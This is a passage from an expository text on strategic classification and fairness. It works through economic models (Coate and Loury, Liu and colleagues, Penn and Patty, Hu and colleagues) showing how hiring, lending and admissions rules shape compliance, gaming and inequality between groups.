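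The tipping point also means that a temporary fault in the data can do permanent damage. Suppose both groups are in the high state, but a poor sample convinces employers that only 10% of one group complies, so they raise that group's cutoff to 2.7. If a quarter of the group reconsiders in each round, true compliance falls from 67% to about 20% after five rounds and 16% after six. The group recovers if employers get perfect data after five rounds, but not if they get it after six, because compliance is then below the tipping point. A high cutoff is by then the accurate response to the group's true compliance, so an auditor who arrived later would find no error.

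### Why accuracy favours the trap

The rule is 98% accurate for the group in the low state and 73% accurate for the group in the high state, but this doesn't mean that it serves the first group better. Its accuracy is high there because it treats everyone in the group the same way, just as a tax authority that audits everybody never misses someone who cheated.

Coate and Loury rank the states in the opposite order, showing that workers and employers are both better off when more of a group is skilled. Workers are more likely to get the better job, and employers choose from a stronger pool. In their model, employers gain from hiring skilled workers, lose from hiring unskilled ones and get nothing from a rejection. Suppose an employer in the worked example likewise gains one unit from each complier it accepts and loses one from each non-complier it accepts. It uses the same cutoffs as an employer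 who wants accuracy, but it prefers the high state, where it gains 0.40 units per applicant, to the low state, where it gains almost nothing. The employer who wants accuracy prefers the low state because accuracy counts a correct rejection as much as a correct acceptance.

An employer who would profit from leaving the trap may be unable to do so alone. Workers in Coate and Loury's model do not know which employer they will meet, so one firm that lowered its cutoff would hire more unskilled people without changing anyone's decision to train. Employers would have to act together, or a government would have to intervene, even if every employer understood how the trap works. Many may not, and Coate and Loury suggest that people often mistake the resulting difference between groups for a fixed trait.

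A single large designer is in a better position, because its rule does affect what people choose. Coate and Loury remark that an employer who deals with its own workforce and understands the situation would try different promotion standards to test its beliefs. In the same model, Somerstep and colleagues find that under certain assumptions a far-sighted employer is able to bring the two groups to an equal outcome and has reason to do so, while an equal outcome is not guaranteed if the employer only reacts. That reason depends on the employer's goal, since an employer who cared only about accuracy would have no reason to leave the low state.

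In this model, employers deal with each group separately, so one group can leave the worse equilibrium without harming the other, and the better-off group has no reason to object. Fang and Moro contrast this with a 2004 model by Andrea Moro and Peter Norman, in which firms need both skilled and unskilled labour and wages depend on how scarce each is. When more of one group trains, skilled workers become less scarce, which weakens the other group's incentive to train. Identical groups can then specialise in different jobs, and the disadvantaged group cannot get the same results by copying the other, because wages would change. This kind of inequality can arise even when there is only one equilibrium in which the groups behave alike.

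### What a shared rule does

The trap in the worked example arises only if employers use a different cutoff for each group. In *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (2017), Lily Hu and Yiling Chen apply the same reasoning to algorithmic fairness and argue that a firm with different prior beliefs about two groups will set different hiring thresholds for them. They also warn that checking fairness at one point, by comparing workers who invested equally, often cannot correct a self-sustaining disadvantage.

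If the employer has to use one cutoff for everyone, identical groups face the same incentive and comply at the same rate. If the groups in the high and low states are the same size, their combined compliance rate is 35%, and the best cutoff for that rate is 1.14. If everyone then reconsiders whether to comply, the gap disappears and 71% of each group complies.

But the groups can also become equal at a low level of compliance. Suppose the trapped group makes up 90% of the applicants. The overall compliance rate is then 9%, and the best shared cutoff is 2.84. Only 4% of each group complies in the next round, and both end up in the low state.

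Coate and Loury recognise that equal treatment of equal test scores would remove the difference in incentives. They set this remedy aside because a regulator could enforce it only by seeing everything that employers see, including impressions from interviews. Equal treatment should be easier to enforce when software decides from recorded inputs.

The remedy also depends on a given signal meaning the same thing in both groups, and often it doesn't. Recommendation letters, for instance, tend to describe equally competent men and women differently. *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) extends Coate and Loury's model to such cases. The same compliance formula describes how people respond, but the institution may use many features instead of a single score, and the features may relate to qualification differently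 in each group.

### When one rule fits everyone, and when it does not

Liu and colleagues begin with the favourable case, in which a single rule classifies everyone in every group perfectly. The incentive gap is then 1, and in the only equilibrium with any compliance, everyone whose cost is below the full stakes complies. Groups with the same costs therefore comply at the same rate.

A nearly perfect rule is almost as good. For a single group, Liu and colleagues prove that if some available rule has error rates of at most ε, and compliance starts between s and 1 − s, then under certain conditions on costs it will end up at

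F(stakes × (1 − ε/s)) or higher.

When error rates are 1% and the starting rate is between 20% and 80%, people respond as if they kept at least 95% of the stakes. A designer can check from data whether such a rule exists. The theorem excludes extreme starting rates because even a very good test helps little there. If 99.9% of applicants comply, an institution that accepts everyone makes fewer mistakes than one that relies on a test with a 1% error rate.

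The trap in the worked example therefore depends on how noisy the signals are. The average signals of compliers and non-compliers are one standard deviation apart. If they were four standard deviations apart, an employer who believed that only 2.3% complied would still set a cutoff that 86% of compliers would pass. Complying would be worth 3.4, so almost everyone would do it, and the low state would disappear.

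The case is less favourable when each group has its own perfect rule but the institution must use one rule for both. In an example from Liu and colleagues, scores lie between 0 and 1, and everyone who scores above 0.4 in group 1 is qualified, while in group 2 only those above 0.8 are. Costs are uniformly distributed from 0 to 1 in both groups, and the stakes are 0.6.

Applicants who score between 0.4 and 0.8 are all qualified if they belong to group 1 and all unqualified if they belong to group 2. The institution cannot treat the two groups differently, so it must accept or reject everyone in that range. Suppose the groups are the same size, and the institution gains as much from a qualified recruit as it loses from an unqualified one. With a cutoff of 0.4, the institution makes no errors on group 1, and 60% of that group qualify, compared with 30% of group 2. The range then contains 40%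 of group 1, all qualified, and 35% of group 2, all unqualified. The institution gains more than it loses by accepting them all, so it keeps the cutoff at 0.4.

If the cutoff is 0.8, group 2 faces the perfect rule, and 60% of group 2 qualifies compared with 20% of group 1. The middle range contains 13% of group 1 and 20% of group 2, so rejecting everyone in that range is the better choice and the cutoff stays at 0.8. Both unequal outcomes are stable. There is also a balanced equilibrium with a cutoff of about 0.57, where 43% of each group qualifies, but a small disturbance moves the cutoff to 0.4 or 0.8.

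Liu and colleagues also find unequal outcomes in a symmetrical case, where neither group starts at a disadvantage because of different score thresholds. Each applicant has several features, and in each group a straight line perfectly separates the qualified from the unqualified, but the two lines point in different directions. If the institution gains more from a qualified recruit than it loses from an unqualified one, it adopts the line of whichever group has more qualified members. When the lines are 45 degrees apart, the favoured group keeps the full incentive to qualify and the other group keeps half. A balanced equilibrium would give each group three-quarters of the full incentive, but it is unstable, and the institution earns less there than in either unequal equilibrium.

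If the institution loses more from an unqualified recruit than it gains from a qualified one, the groups' qualification rates never settle. The institution adopts the line of the group with fewer qualified members, since that group has more people to screen out. This gives the group's members a stronger incentive to become qualified, and their qualification rate rises above the other group's. The institution then switches to the other group's line, so the favoured group keeps alternating.

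These results are weaker evidence for the power of feedback than the Coate and Loury model, because they also involve a misspecified model. No single cutoff or line fits both groups, and feedback sustains the institution's choice of whom to misjudge. Separate rules remove the misspecification. In the score example, 60% of each group qualifies when each has its own cutoff. More generally, Liu and colleagues prove that if a perfect rule exists for each group, separate rules raise every group to the highest qualification rate its costs allow.

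### Separate rules and subsidies when signals are noisy

Separate rules do not remove the trap that noisy signals create within a group. Liu and colleagues show that each group can then still have multiple equilibria, whatever features and rules the institution uses. A group that starts with a low qualification rate can do worse under its own rule than under a shared one, because the rule that best fits its current behaviour gives its members less reason to qualify. In the worked example, separate cutoffs keep the two identical groups at different qualification rates, whereas a shared cutoff can make those rates equal.

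Liu and colleagues simulated this using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. For each of four racial groups, the data show how scores were distributed among people who later repaid their debts and among those who defaulted. The two distributions overlap heavily in every group, so no rule based on the scores comes close to separating repayers from defaulters perfectly. The researchers themselves added the behavioural assumptions that people must invest to become able to repay and that a bank keeps refitting its cutoff.

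When costs were spread evenly, separate rules raised the final qualification rates of white and Asian borrowers and lowered those of Black and Hispanic borrowers, all by less than 3 percentage points. The effects were much larger in a second experiment with only Asian and Hispanic borrowers, where the researchers chose two-peaked cost distributions that create several equilibria. If qualification rates started too low or too high, separate rules left one of the groups far below the level it would have reached under a shared rule.

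Subsidies change people's costs instead of the decision rule. Liu and colleagues prove that a subsidy that lowers the cost of qualifying across the whole range of costs creates a new equilibrium with a higher qualification rate than the old one, even when signals are noisy. They do not prove that the group will reach it, but in the worked example it does if people adjust gradually. When a subsidy cuts the average cost of complying from 1 to 0.75, the low state disappears and compliance climbs from 2% to about 72%. The subsidy can be temporary, because once compliance has passed 18%, the group continues to the high state without it.

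Subsidies matter most when one group has higher costs to begin with. In the symmetrical case with two lines, a large enough difference in costs eliminates both the balanced equilibrium and the one that favours the disadvantaged group, so the institution always ends up with the other group's line. A sufficient subsidy restores the missing equilibria, though the other group may do worse in some of them.

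The credit simulation had the same mixed results. Lowering the average cost for Black borrowers generally raised their final qualification rate, under both shared and separate rules, but large subsidies reduced other groups' rates. When the average cost for Black borrowers fell below 0.35, compared with 0.6 for everyone else, their own rate began to fall too. By then, under separate rules, the bank and the borrowers were overshooting in response to each other and never settled, much as in the full-step version of the worked example.

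The simulation shows what the model can produce from real score distributions but does not measure how borrowers behave. The costs are invented, and the data contain no record of anyone responding to a lending rule. Liu and colleagues say that their assumptions may not suit lending and that their results are not policy advice. For example, a capable business owner may default because of a recession, and no investment in becoming creditworthy would prevent the default.

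### Gaps that survive a shared rule

In every model so far, groups with the same costs and signals become equal as soon as they face the same rule. *Unintended Selection* (Raab and Liu, 2021) describes a case where they do not. The groups differ only in size and in how many members start out qualified. A bank uses one cutoff for everyone and always has the correct model, but people copy those around them instead of calculating whether qualifying is worth it.

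Each person belongs to an isolated community and sees only how its members have fared. If a neighbour built up a credit history and now runs a successful business, others may do the same. If unqualified neighbours also get loans and seem to prosper, qualifying may look like a waste of effort. People are more likely to imitate a strategy if it is successful and if many of their neighbours already follow it. Let W₁ be the average success of qualified people and W₀ that of unqualified people. Then, in every community,

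odds of being qualified next round = current odds × W₁/W₀.

Since everyone faces the same cutoff, the ratio W₁/W₀ is the same in all communities. Each community's odds of qualification therefore rise or fall by the same factor, and the ratio between two communities' odds never changes. Suppose two communities of equal size start with qualification rates of 20% and 50%, so the odds are four times as high in the second. If the overall rate settles at 50%, the communities end up at 33% and 67%, and the gap grows from 30 points to 33.

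The process stops when qualified and unqualified people are equally successful, because nobody then has a reason to switch. The bank's cutoff depends only on the overall qualification rate, so any split between the communities that gives the same overall rate can also last. If an event narrows the gap without changing the overall rate, the gap stays narrower, but nothing in the process pushes it towards zero. Error-rate balance holds throughout, because both communities face the same cutoff and their scores are equally informative.

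Separate cutoffs close the gap between groups in Raab and Liu's simulation but preserve it in the worked example, where a shared cutoff removes it. In the simulation, each group on its own has a single stable qualification rate, and a bank that sets the most profitable cutoff for each group brings both to that rate. A designer choosing between separate and shared cutoffs would therefore need to know whether people respond to their own prospects or to their neighbours' experience. Raab and Liu also propose a gentler correction, in which the bank shifts each group's cutoff slightly in proportion to the remaining gap. In their simulation, this closes the gap but causes small departures from error-rate balance.

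The result assumes that communities do not learn from one another. Raab and Liu call this their most tenuous assumption and expect that even fairly weak contact between groups would eventually make them equal. They also caution that people may copy each other across lines of race and sex. Their model fits their own example of remote towns served by the same regional bank better than it fits men and women who live in the same households.

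## Why might the most accurate rule raise compliance in one group and lower it in another?

Most of the employers and banks in the previous models react to current behaviour. A designer that can commit to a rule can also influence how many people will comply before it classifies them. Penn and Patty show that if such a designer cares only about accuracy, it may encourage compliance in one group and discourage it in another.

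### What the designer wants

In *Classification in Equilibrium*, the designer knows the distribution of costs in the group but not any individual's cost. The designer announces a rule before people decide whether to comply, then applies it to their signals even if a different rule would later seem better.

The designer's goal is the set of values it assigns to the four possible outcomes. Penn and Patty write A for compliers and B for non-compliers.

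| Designer's goal | Complier, favourable decision (A₁) | Complier, unfavourable decision (A₀) | Non-complier, favourable decision (B₀) | Non-complier, unfavourable decision (B₁) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Compliance | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Precision of at least p | 1 − p | 0 | −p | 0 |
| Accuracy with a taste for punishment | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

*Precision* is the share of favourable decisions that go to compliers. Suppose a lender wants at least 80% of its loans to go to people who repay. It can score each loan 0.2 if the borrower repays and −0.8 if the borrower defaults, and score each refusal zero. The total is positive exactly when precision is above 80%. The punitive designer in the last row values accuracy but gets an extra half point for every unfavourable decision, deserved or not.

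### Why the best rule has a single cutoff

According to Theorem 1 in the paper, no rule can beat the best rule with a single cutoff, including rules that approve only people with middling signals or approve some people at random. The best single-cutoff rule is either a *positive threshold rule*, which gives the favourable decision to people with signals above the cutoff, or a *negative threshold rule*, which gives it to people with signals below. The cutoff can also be so extreme that everyone gets the same decision. The theorem assumes that a higher signal always makes it more likely that the person complied. It still holds if the designer can approve only a limited share of people, but if people can cheat by imitating compliance, the best rule may need two cutoffs.

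For a designer who wants accuracy, Penn gives a proof that compares rules with the same incentive gap. These rules all produce the same compliance rate, π, because compliance depends on the rule only through the gap. Since the true positive rate equals the false positive rate plus the gap,

accuracy = (1 − π) + π × gap + (2π − 1) × FPR.

Only the last term differs between these rules. The designer wants the highest possible false positive rate if more than half of the group complies, and the lowest if less than half does. Among rules with a given gap, the ones with the highest and lowest false positive rates are both threshold rules.

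In the hiring example, the signals follow bell curves centred on 0 for non-compliers and 1 for compliers. Accepting everyone above −0.1 produces the same gap, 0.32, as accepting everyone above 1.1. If that gap leads 81% of a group to comply, the low cutoff is 79% accurate, but the high cutoff is only 54% accurate because it refuses more than half of the compliers.

The same reasoning applies when the gap is negative, so that complying reduces a person's chance of a favourable decision. To discourage compliance, the designer has to approve some non-compliers, and each of those approvals is an error. A negative threshold rule makes the fewest such errors, because very low signals come almost entirely from non-compliers. With the signals above, approving everyone below −1.4 approves 8% of non-compliers. Approving a random 35% of people with signals between −1 and 0 would create the same disincentive,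 but would approve 12% of non-compliers.

### Why accuracy can favour low compliance

A designer who wants accuracy might discourage compliance because a group is hardest to classify when half of its members comply. The designer then has only the signal to rely on. When nearly everyone behaves the same way, the designer can be right most of the time by assuming that each person is typical.

With the same signals, the most accurate rule that takes behaviour as given is 69% accurate when half the group complies, 81% when 20% or 80% complies, and 90% when 10% or 90% complies. Accuracy therefore rises as compliance moves away from 50% in either direction. The designer does not value compliance for its own sake, so it moves compliance in whichever direction gains more accuracy, after subtracting the errors needed to change behaviour.

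### Two groups with opposite incentives

Penn and Patty work through an example with two groups in their slides *Algorithmic Classification*. The stakes are 5 and the signals are the same as above. Costs of complying follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, but the mean is 0.5 in one group and 0.75 in the other. The table shows the most accurate rule for each group and its effects.

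| | Lower-cost group | Higher-cost group |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere compliance | 31% | 23% |
| Who gets the favourable decision | Signals above −0.2 | Signals below −1.4 |
| True positive rate | 88% | 0.8% |
| False positive rate | 58% | 8% |
| Gain from complying | 1.53 | −0.36 |
| Compliance under the rule | 85% | 13% |
| Accuracy | 81% | 80% |
| Share of group with favourable decisions | 84% | 7% |

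The groups began 8 percentage points apart and end up more than 70 points apart. Penn and Patty point out that the rules classify both groups correctly about 80% of the time, so someone who compared only overall accuracy would see almost no difference. But the disparity would be obvious to anyone who checked error-rate balance, because a complier has an 88% chance of a favourable decision in one group and less than a 1% chance in the other.

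Encouraging the higher-cost group to comply instead would lower accuracy by only about one percentage point. In *Optimal classification with endogenous behavior*, Penn calculates that the best positive rule for this group has a cutoff of about −0.1, leads 81% of the group to comply, and is 78.7% accurate. Under the negative rule, 13% comply and accuracy is 79.8% (Penn reports 80.1%, which comes from rounded inputs).

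The people in the group have much more at stake. The positive rule would give 80% of them the favourable decision, while the negative rule gives it to 7%. Even someone who did not comply would have a 54% chance under the positive rule, compared with at most 8% for anyone under the negative rule, so every member would be better off in expectation under the positive rule.

*Classification in Equilibrium* includes a single-group example where the negative rule has a slightly larger advantage. The stakes are 4, and costs have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so sincere compliance is 16%. The best positive rule is 85% accurate and produces 91% compliance, while the best negative rule is 87% accurate and produces 7% compliance. Under the negative rule, 87% of the population are non-compliers who get the unfavourable decision. Another 6% are non-compliers who get the favourable one, and these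 errors keep compliance low.

Sometimes the designer has to randomise to get this effect. In *Classification algorithms and social outcomes*, Penn and Patty study a signal with only two values and find that a designer who wants accuracy may deliberately add noise to its decisions. Suppose a good-or-bad signal is right 70% of the time, and the stakes and costs are those of the higher-cost group. The most accurate rule then refuses everyone with a good signal and approves a random 6% of those with a bad one. This rule is 77.7% accurate, while refusing everyone would be 77.3% accurate.

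### How much depends on the numbers?

The slides also state that, for any stakes above zero and any signal accuracy, there are two cost distributions for which the most accurate rules push compliance in opposite directions. This result doesn't show how common such pairs are. To give a sense of this, the next table changes the group's mean cost but keeps the example's stakes and signals. It lists the accuracy of each rule, followed by the compliance rate the rule produces.

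| Mean cost | Best positive rule | Refuse everyone | Best negative rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | **81.4%** (85% comply) | 69.1% (31% comply) | 74.8% (15% comply) |
| 0.75 | 78.7% (81% comply) | 77.3% (23% comply) | **79.8%** (13% comply) |
| 1 | 75.9% (76% comply) | 84.1% (16% comply) | **84.7%** (12% comply) |

The most accurate rule switches from positive to negative when a group's mean cost passes about 0.71, so a small difference in mean cost can lead to a large difference in behaviour. Under the most accurate rule for each group, 82% of people comply in a group with a mean cost of 0.70, compared with 14% in a group with a mean cost of 0.72. Above a mean cost of about 1.26, so few people comply sincerely that discouraging the rest is not worth the errors, and the most accurate rule is to refuse everyone.

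For the group with a mean cost of 0.75, the stakes must also be between about 2.6 and 5.5 for the negative rule to be the most accurate. If they are lower, people respond too weakly, and the designer does best to refuse everyone. If they are higher, a positive rule is the most accurate because it can get nearly the whole group to comply.

Better signals remove the problem for this group. If the average signals of compliers and non-compliers were two standard deviations apart instead of one, the best positive rule would be 96% accurate and the best negative rule about 80%. Some other pair of groups would still face opposite incentives, by Penn and Patty's result. But in this example, polarisation occurs only when the signal is noisy and the group's costs are neither very low nor very high.

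### Which goals rule out negative thresholds?

Theorem 2 in *Classification in Equilibrium* identifies goals for which a negative threshold rule is never best, apart from the extreme cases that treat everybody alike. It requires

A₁ ≥ B₀, A₀ ≥ B₁, and either A₁ ≥ A₀ or B₁ ≥ B₀.

The first two conditions mean that, among people who get the same decision, the designer values a complier at least as much as a non-complier. The last means that, for compliers, non-compliers or both, the designer values a correct decision at least as much as a wrong one. The paper's informal summary requires this for both, but the theorem and its proof require it for only one.

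The proof compares a negative threshold rule with two simpler ones, approving everyone and refusing everyone. Compliance is at its sincere level under both simpler rules. The negative rule lowers compliance below that level, which cannot help a designer who values compliers at least as much as non-compliers for any given decision. It also favours the people least likely to have complied. At least one of the simpler rules is therefore better.

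Accuracy fails the second condition. A designer who wants accuracy scores 1 for refusing a non-complier and 0 for refusing a complier, so they prefer the people they refuse to be non-compliers. If they plan to refuse most of a group, they gain when fewer of its members comply.

A minimum-precision goal meets all the conditions. The designer gains from approving compliers, loses from approving non-compliers and gets nothing from a refusal, so it has no reason to discourage people from complying just to refuse them. The employers in Coate and Loury's hiring model have the same kind of goal. For the higher-cost group, a designer with p = 0.5 would choose a positive cutoff of about 0.1, and 85% of the group would comply. The rule would be 77% accurate, about three percentage points below the most accurate rule. A goal of maximising compliance also meets the conditions.

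Penn and Patty show that each condition is needed. For each one, they give a case in which only that condition fails and a negative threshold rule is best. In one case, the designer gets 1 for approving a non-complier, 0.5 for approving a complier and nothing for refusals. The designer might be a card company that earns more from customers who pay late. Half the population would comply sincerely, but the designer's best rule refuses only the people with the highest signals, and compliance falls to 17%.

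### Aligned incentives and their price

A regulator could also restrict the rule instead of changing the designer's goal. In their paper on fairness criteria, Penn and Patty define *aligned incentives* as the requirement that a rule not lower any group's compliance rate below its sincere level. Their summary of *Classification algorithms and social outcomes* instead describes it as offering people in different groups similar incentives. That requirement is stricter, because a rule could encourage one group strongly and another barely without lowering either group's compliance below its sincere level.

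Aligning incentives for the higher-cost group in the example means switching to the positive rule, which lowers the designer's accuracy by about one point and raises compliance from 13% to 81%.

The requirement does much less for a group with a mean cost of 1. Without a negative threshold, the designer's most accurate option for this group is to refuse everyone. This satisfies aligned incentives because compliance stays at its sincere level of 16%, compared with 12% under the negative rule. Raising compliance to 76% would reduce accuracy by almost nine points. With these stakes and signals, refusing everyone is more accurate than the best positive rule whenever the mean cost is above about 0.78. Aligned incentives therefore prevent the designer from discouraging compliance in a group but do not require the designer to encourage it.

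A minimum-precision goal has the same limitation. If a designer requires very high precision for a group with high costs and noisy signals, the best option may be to refuse everyone in that group.

### Can a more punitive designer be better for everyone?

Penn and Patty's slides also give an example where a taste for punishment benefits the people a designer classifies. Costs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the stakes are 2. The signals are very informative, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around a mean of 0 for non-compliers and 1 for compliers.

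A designer who cares only about accuracy sets a cutoff of 0.462. Almost no one gets the wrong decision, so complying is worth nearly the full stakes and 98% of people comply. The punitive designer in the payoff table gets 1.5 for refusing a non-complier but only 1 for approving a complier, so this designer wants some people not to comply. Lowering the cutoff to 0.125 lets about 11% of non-compliers through, which makes complying worth less and reduces compliance to 96%.

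The people being classified prefer the more lenient rule. Compliers are almost certain to get the favourable decision under either rule, but the lenient rule raises non-compliers' chance of getting it from almost zero to 11%. Anyone who stops complying does so because it makes them better off. The designer accepts a few more wrong approvals in exchange for having more non-compliers to punish.

This is a useful warning against judging a rule by its designer's motives, but a small change in the bonus for each unfavourable decision would reverse the result. The designer's payoff is 1.013 under the lenient rule and 1.000 if it refuses everyone. If the bonus were 0.52 instead of 0.5, the designer would choose to refuse nearly everyone, and everybody would be worse off. The calculation also leaves out people harmed by non-compliance, such as other road users when a city issues speeding tickets.

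Voters may be able to restrain a predatory designer by changing the rewards and penalties attached to its decisions. Penn and Patty (2023), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Democracy*, let the public set these stakes, with the penalties funding the rewards. If the stakes are large enough, a designer can produce almost any compliance rate from 0% to 100%. But when voters choose the stakes, they adjust them until compliance is at the level the median voter wants, whichever informative rule the designer uses. If a designer who wants ticket revenue tries to encourage offences, voters who value compliance can set the stakes to zero. People then ignore the rule, and compliance returns to its sincere level. In some cases, however, the public's choice of stakes leads to a useless rule that is worse for the median voter, the designer and society as a whole.

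### Would the designer keep to the rule?

The most serious objection to negative thresholds is that a designer would want to abandon them once people had responded. When behaviour is fixed, people with higher signals are more likely to have complied, so approving low signals and refusing high ones can only reduce accuracy. In the two-group example, 13% of the higher-cost group complies under the negative rule. If the designer then refitted the rule to that behaviour, it would approve people with signals above 2.4 and its accuracy would rise from 80% to 87%. People who expected this would not respond to the announced rule.

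A designer who retrains would treat the two groups almost alike. If a quarter of each group reconsiders in each round, compliance settles at 74% in the lower-cost group and 71% in the higher-cost group. These are the only equilibria of retraining in this example, so neither group can get stuck at low compliance, as a group can in the hiring model. The rules are 77% and 75% accurate. By committing to a rule instead, the designer gains about four points of accuracy in each group, but the gap in compliance grows from 3 points to more than 70.

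Penn and Patty acknowledge that some of their results depend on commitment power, which they present mainly as an advantage that often allows better social outcomes. The positive rule in the example also needs commitment. Once 85% of the lower-cost group complies, the designer could raise accuracy from 81% to 85% by relaxing the cutoff from −0.2 to −1.2, but people would then have much less reason to comply. So if designers can commit to rules that encourage good behaviour, for instance because a law or contract fixes the rule in advance, they may also be able to commit to harmful ones. The objection is strong where organisations refit their models often, as is usual, and weaker where rules are fixed for years.

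### Would anyone openly reward worse scores?

Penn and Patty's examples are theoretical, and none describes an agency that openly prefers applicants with worse scores. Penn explains that such a rule would be hard to defend because it violates *score monotonicity*, the principle that stronger evidence of compliance should never reduce a person's chance of a favourable decision, and because a court could see it as arbitrary discrimination.

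One reply is that outsiders might not notice. The signal may combine many facts about a person, and an applicant who sees only a refusal cannot tell whether their score was high or low. Penn accordingly says her results matter most where nobody audits the rule. But secrecy also weakens the designer's influence, because a negative threshold changes behaviour only if people realise that complying will hurt their chances. If they realise this, a regulator or journalist could too. The reply works best where people learn from experience, for example by seeing neighbours who complied get refused.

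Large disparities can arise even without negative thresholds. A rule that respects score monotonicity can never push compliance below its sincere level, so a law requiring monotonicity would also guarantee aligned incentives. But the law would still allow a designer to refuse everyone in a group. In the example, the most accurate monotonic rules produce 85% compliance in a group with a mean cost of 0.5 and 16% in a group with a mean cost of 1. An agency or lender could present its refusals in the higher-cost group as ordinary caution about a risky group, although they also remove the group's reason to comply.

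### Would the designer know enough?

Unlike the designer in the model, a real designer would have to infer the cost distribution from how people respond, and the responses to its past rules might not be enough. If it has only used positive thresholds, it has seen how many people comply when complying helps their chances, but not how many would stop if complying hurt them. To learn that, it would have to try a negative threshold or make an assumption about the shape of the distribution.

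Small estimation errors can also lead the designer to choose the wrong rule. Suppose the group's true mean cost is 0.70 but the designer estimates 0.75. The designer will choose the negative rule, which is 78.8% accurate for this group, although the best positive rule would have been 79.2% accurate.

These difficulties make it unlikely that a designer would calculate the exact rule in the model. But a designer who tries many rules, measures the accuracy of each after people have responded and keeps the most accurate could still arrive at a rule that discourages compliance, without anyone intending it. The two rules in the last example differ by less than half a point of accuracy, so a designer who monitored only accuracy would hardly notice which one they had chosen, even though 82% of the group would comply under one and 14% under the other.

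## What changes when people can cheat instead of complying?

In the models so far, people could improve their signal only by changing their behaviour. Often they can improve it more easily without changing the behaviour the designer cares about. A student can raise a test score by learning tricks instead of the subject, and an under-reporting taxpayer can pay an adviser to make the return look ordinary.

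In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) ask when a designer can get people to make useful efforts instead of cheating. In their classroom example, a teacher sees only a test mark and a homework mark. Studying raises both marks, cheating on the test raises only the test mark, and looking up homework answers raises only the homework mark.

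Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to both a student's test mark and homework mark, while an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test mark alone and an hour of looking up answers adds 3 points to the homework mark alone. If the grade depends only on the test, cheating raises it most. If both marks count equally, studying raises the grade by 2 points an hour, and cheating or looking up answers raises it by only 1.5. But if cheating and looking up answers each added 5 points an hour, a student who spent half an hour on each would gain 2.5 points on both marks, more than the 2 points from an hour of studying. No grading scheme that rewards better marks could then make studying the best choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the same limit holds generally, so a designer can induce the effort it wants only if people cannot get better signals by shifting that effort elsewhere.

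### When some people can game the rule more cheaply

Many computer scientists have studied the case where people can change only their signals. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between a Jury, which publishes a rule, and a Contestant, who can alter his features at some cost before the Jury applies the rule. For example, the number of books in a home predicts success at school, so parents might buy books that nobody reads. The right decision depends on the Contestant's original features, so his true label never changes. For a broad class of cost functions, Hardt and colleagues show that a Jury that anticipates gaming can come arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy.

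That result assumes that everyone faces the same costs. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) lets costs differ between an advantaged group A and a disadvantaged group B. The main example is preparation for the SAT, a US college admissions test, which the paper treats as raising scores without making students better prepared for college. The college knows everyone's costs and how scores relate to true quality, so its data and model are correct, but it must use one rule for both groups.

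Suppose a college wants to admit applicants whose true score, meaning their score without preparation, is at least 60. True scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 in each of two equally large groups, A and B, and admission is worth 1 to every applicant. Each extra point costs 0.05 in group A and 0.1 in group B, so applicants will raise their scores by up to 20 points in group A and 10 in group B. A cutoff of 80 would classify group A perfectly and a cutoff of 70 would do the same for group B, but the college must use one cutoff for both.

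| Cutoff | Errors in group A | Errors in group B | Accuracy | Average cost of admission for the qualified, group A | Average cost of admission for the qualified, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Admits 20% wrongly | Admits 10% wrongly | 85% | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | Admits 10% wrongly | None | 95% | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 75 | Admits 5% wrongly | Rejects 5% wrongly | 95% | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 80 | None | Rejects 10% wrongly | 95% | 0.25 | 0.50 |

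Any cutoff between 70 and 80 is equally accurate here. Hu and colleagues prove that whatever weight the college puts on each type of error, its best cutoff lies between the two groups' perfect cutoffs. Within that range, the college's only errors are admitting some unqualified members of group A and rejecting some qualified members of group B, so all the errors favour group A, the advantaged group.

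The last two columns show the *social burden*, which *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines as the average cost that qualified people would have to bear to be accepted, including those who would give up instead. In the paper's model, an institution that ignores gaming uses the cutoff that would be best if nobody gamed, like the 60 in the table. Milli and colleagues prove that any more accurate cutoff also imposes a higher burden. If each improvement costs one group more than the other, raising the cutoff never narrows the gap in burden between them and usually widens it. In the table, moving the cutoff from 70 to 80 doesn't increase accuracy but quadruples the gap, from about 0.06 to 0.25.

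The gap can also grow when raising a score is equally hard for both groups, if qualified members of one group tend to have lower scores. Milli and colleagues found this pattern in US credit data, where Black borrowers who repaid their debts had lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Raising the lending cutoff therefore increased the relative burden on Black borrowers. They assumed how hard it is to gain each extra point of credit score, so their calculation shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

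In the hiring model, commitment could produce a more skilled workforce. Here, a designer who commits to the most accurate rule imposes the highest burden of any equilibrium, while equilibria in which the designer only reacts can have lower cutoffs. The extra spending that commitment causes doesn't improve anyone's ability, because ability is fixed.

### Subsidies that help only the designer

Helping the disadvantaged group pay for preparation can make members of both groups worse off, as Hu and colleagues show with an example. Features are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the true threshold for being qualified is 0.4 for group A and 0.3 for group B. Without a subsidy, the college sets its cutoff at 0.398, which classifies group B perfectly but admits unqualified members of group A whose original features are between 0.272 and 0.4.

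The college then decides to pay 44% of group B's costs. Since group B can now afford larger improvements, the college raises the cutoff to 0.546 to keep out unqualified members of group A. It now wrongly rejects members of group B who start between 0.3 and 0.348, all of whom it used to admit. Those it still admits often pay more despite the subsidy. For someone in group B who starts at 0.35, the cost of admission rises from 0.47 to 0.99, almost the full value of a place. Group A faces the higher cutoff without any subsidy. Only the college gains, because the drop in its error rate from 6.4% to 2.4% of all applicants outweighs what it spends on the subsidy.

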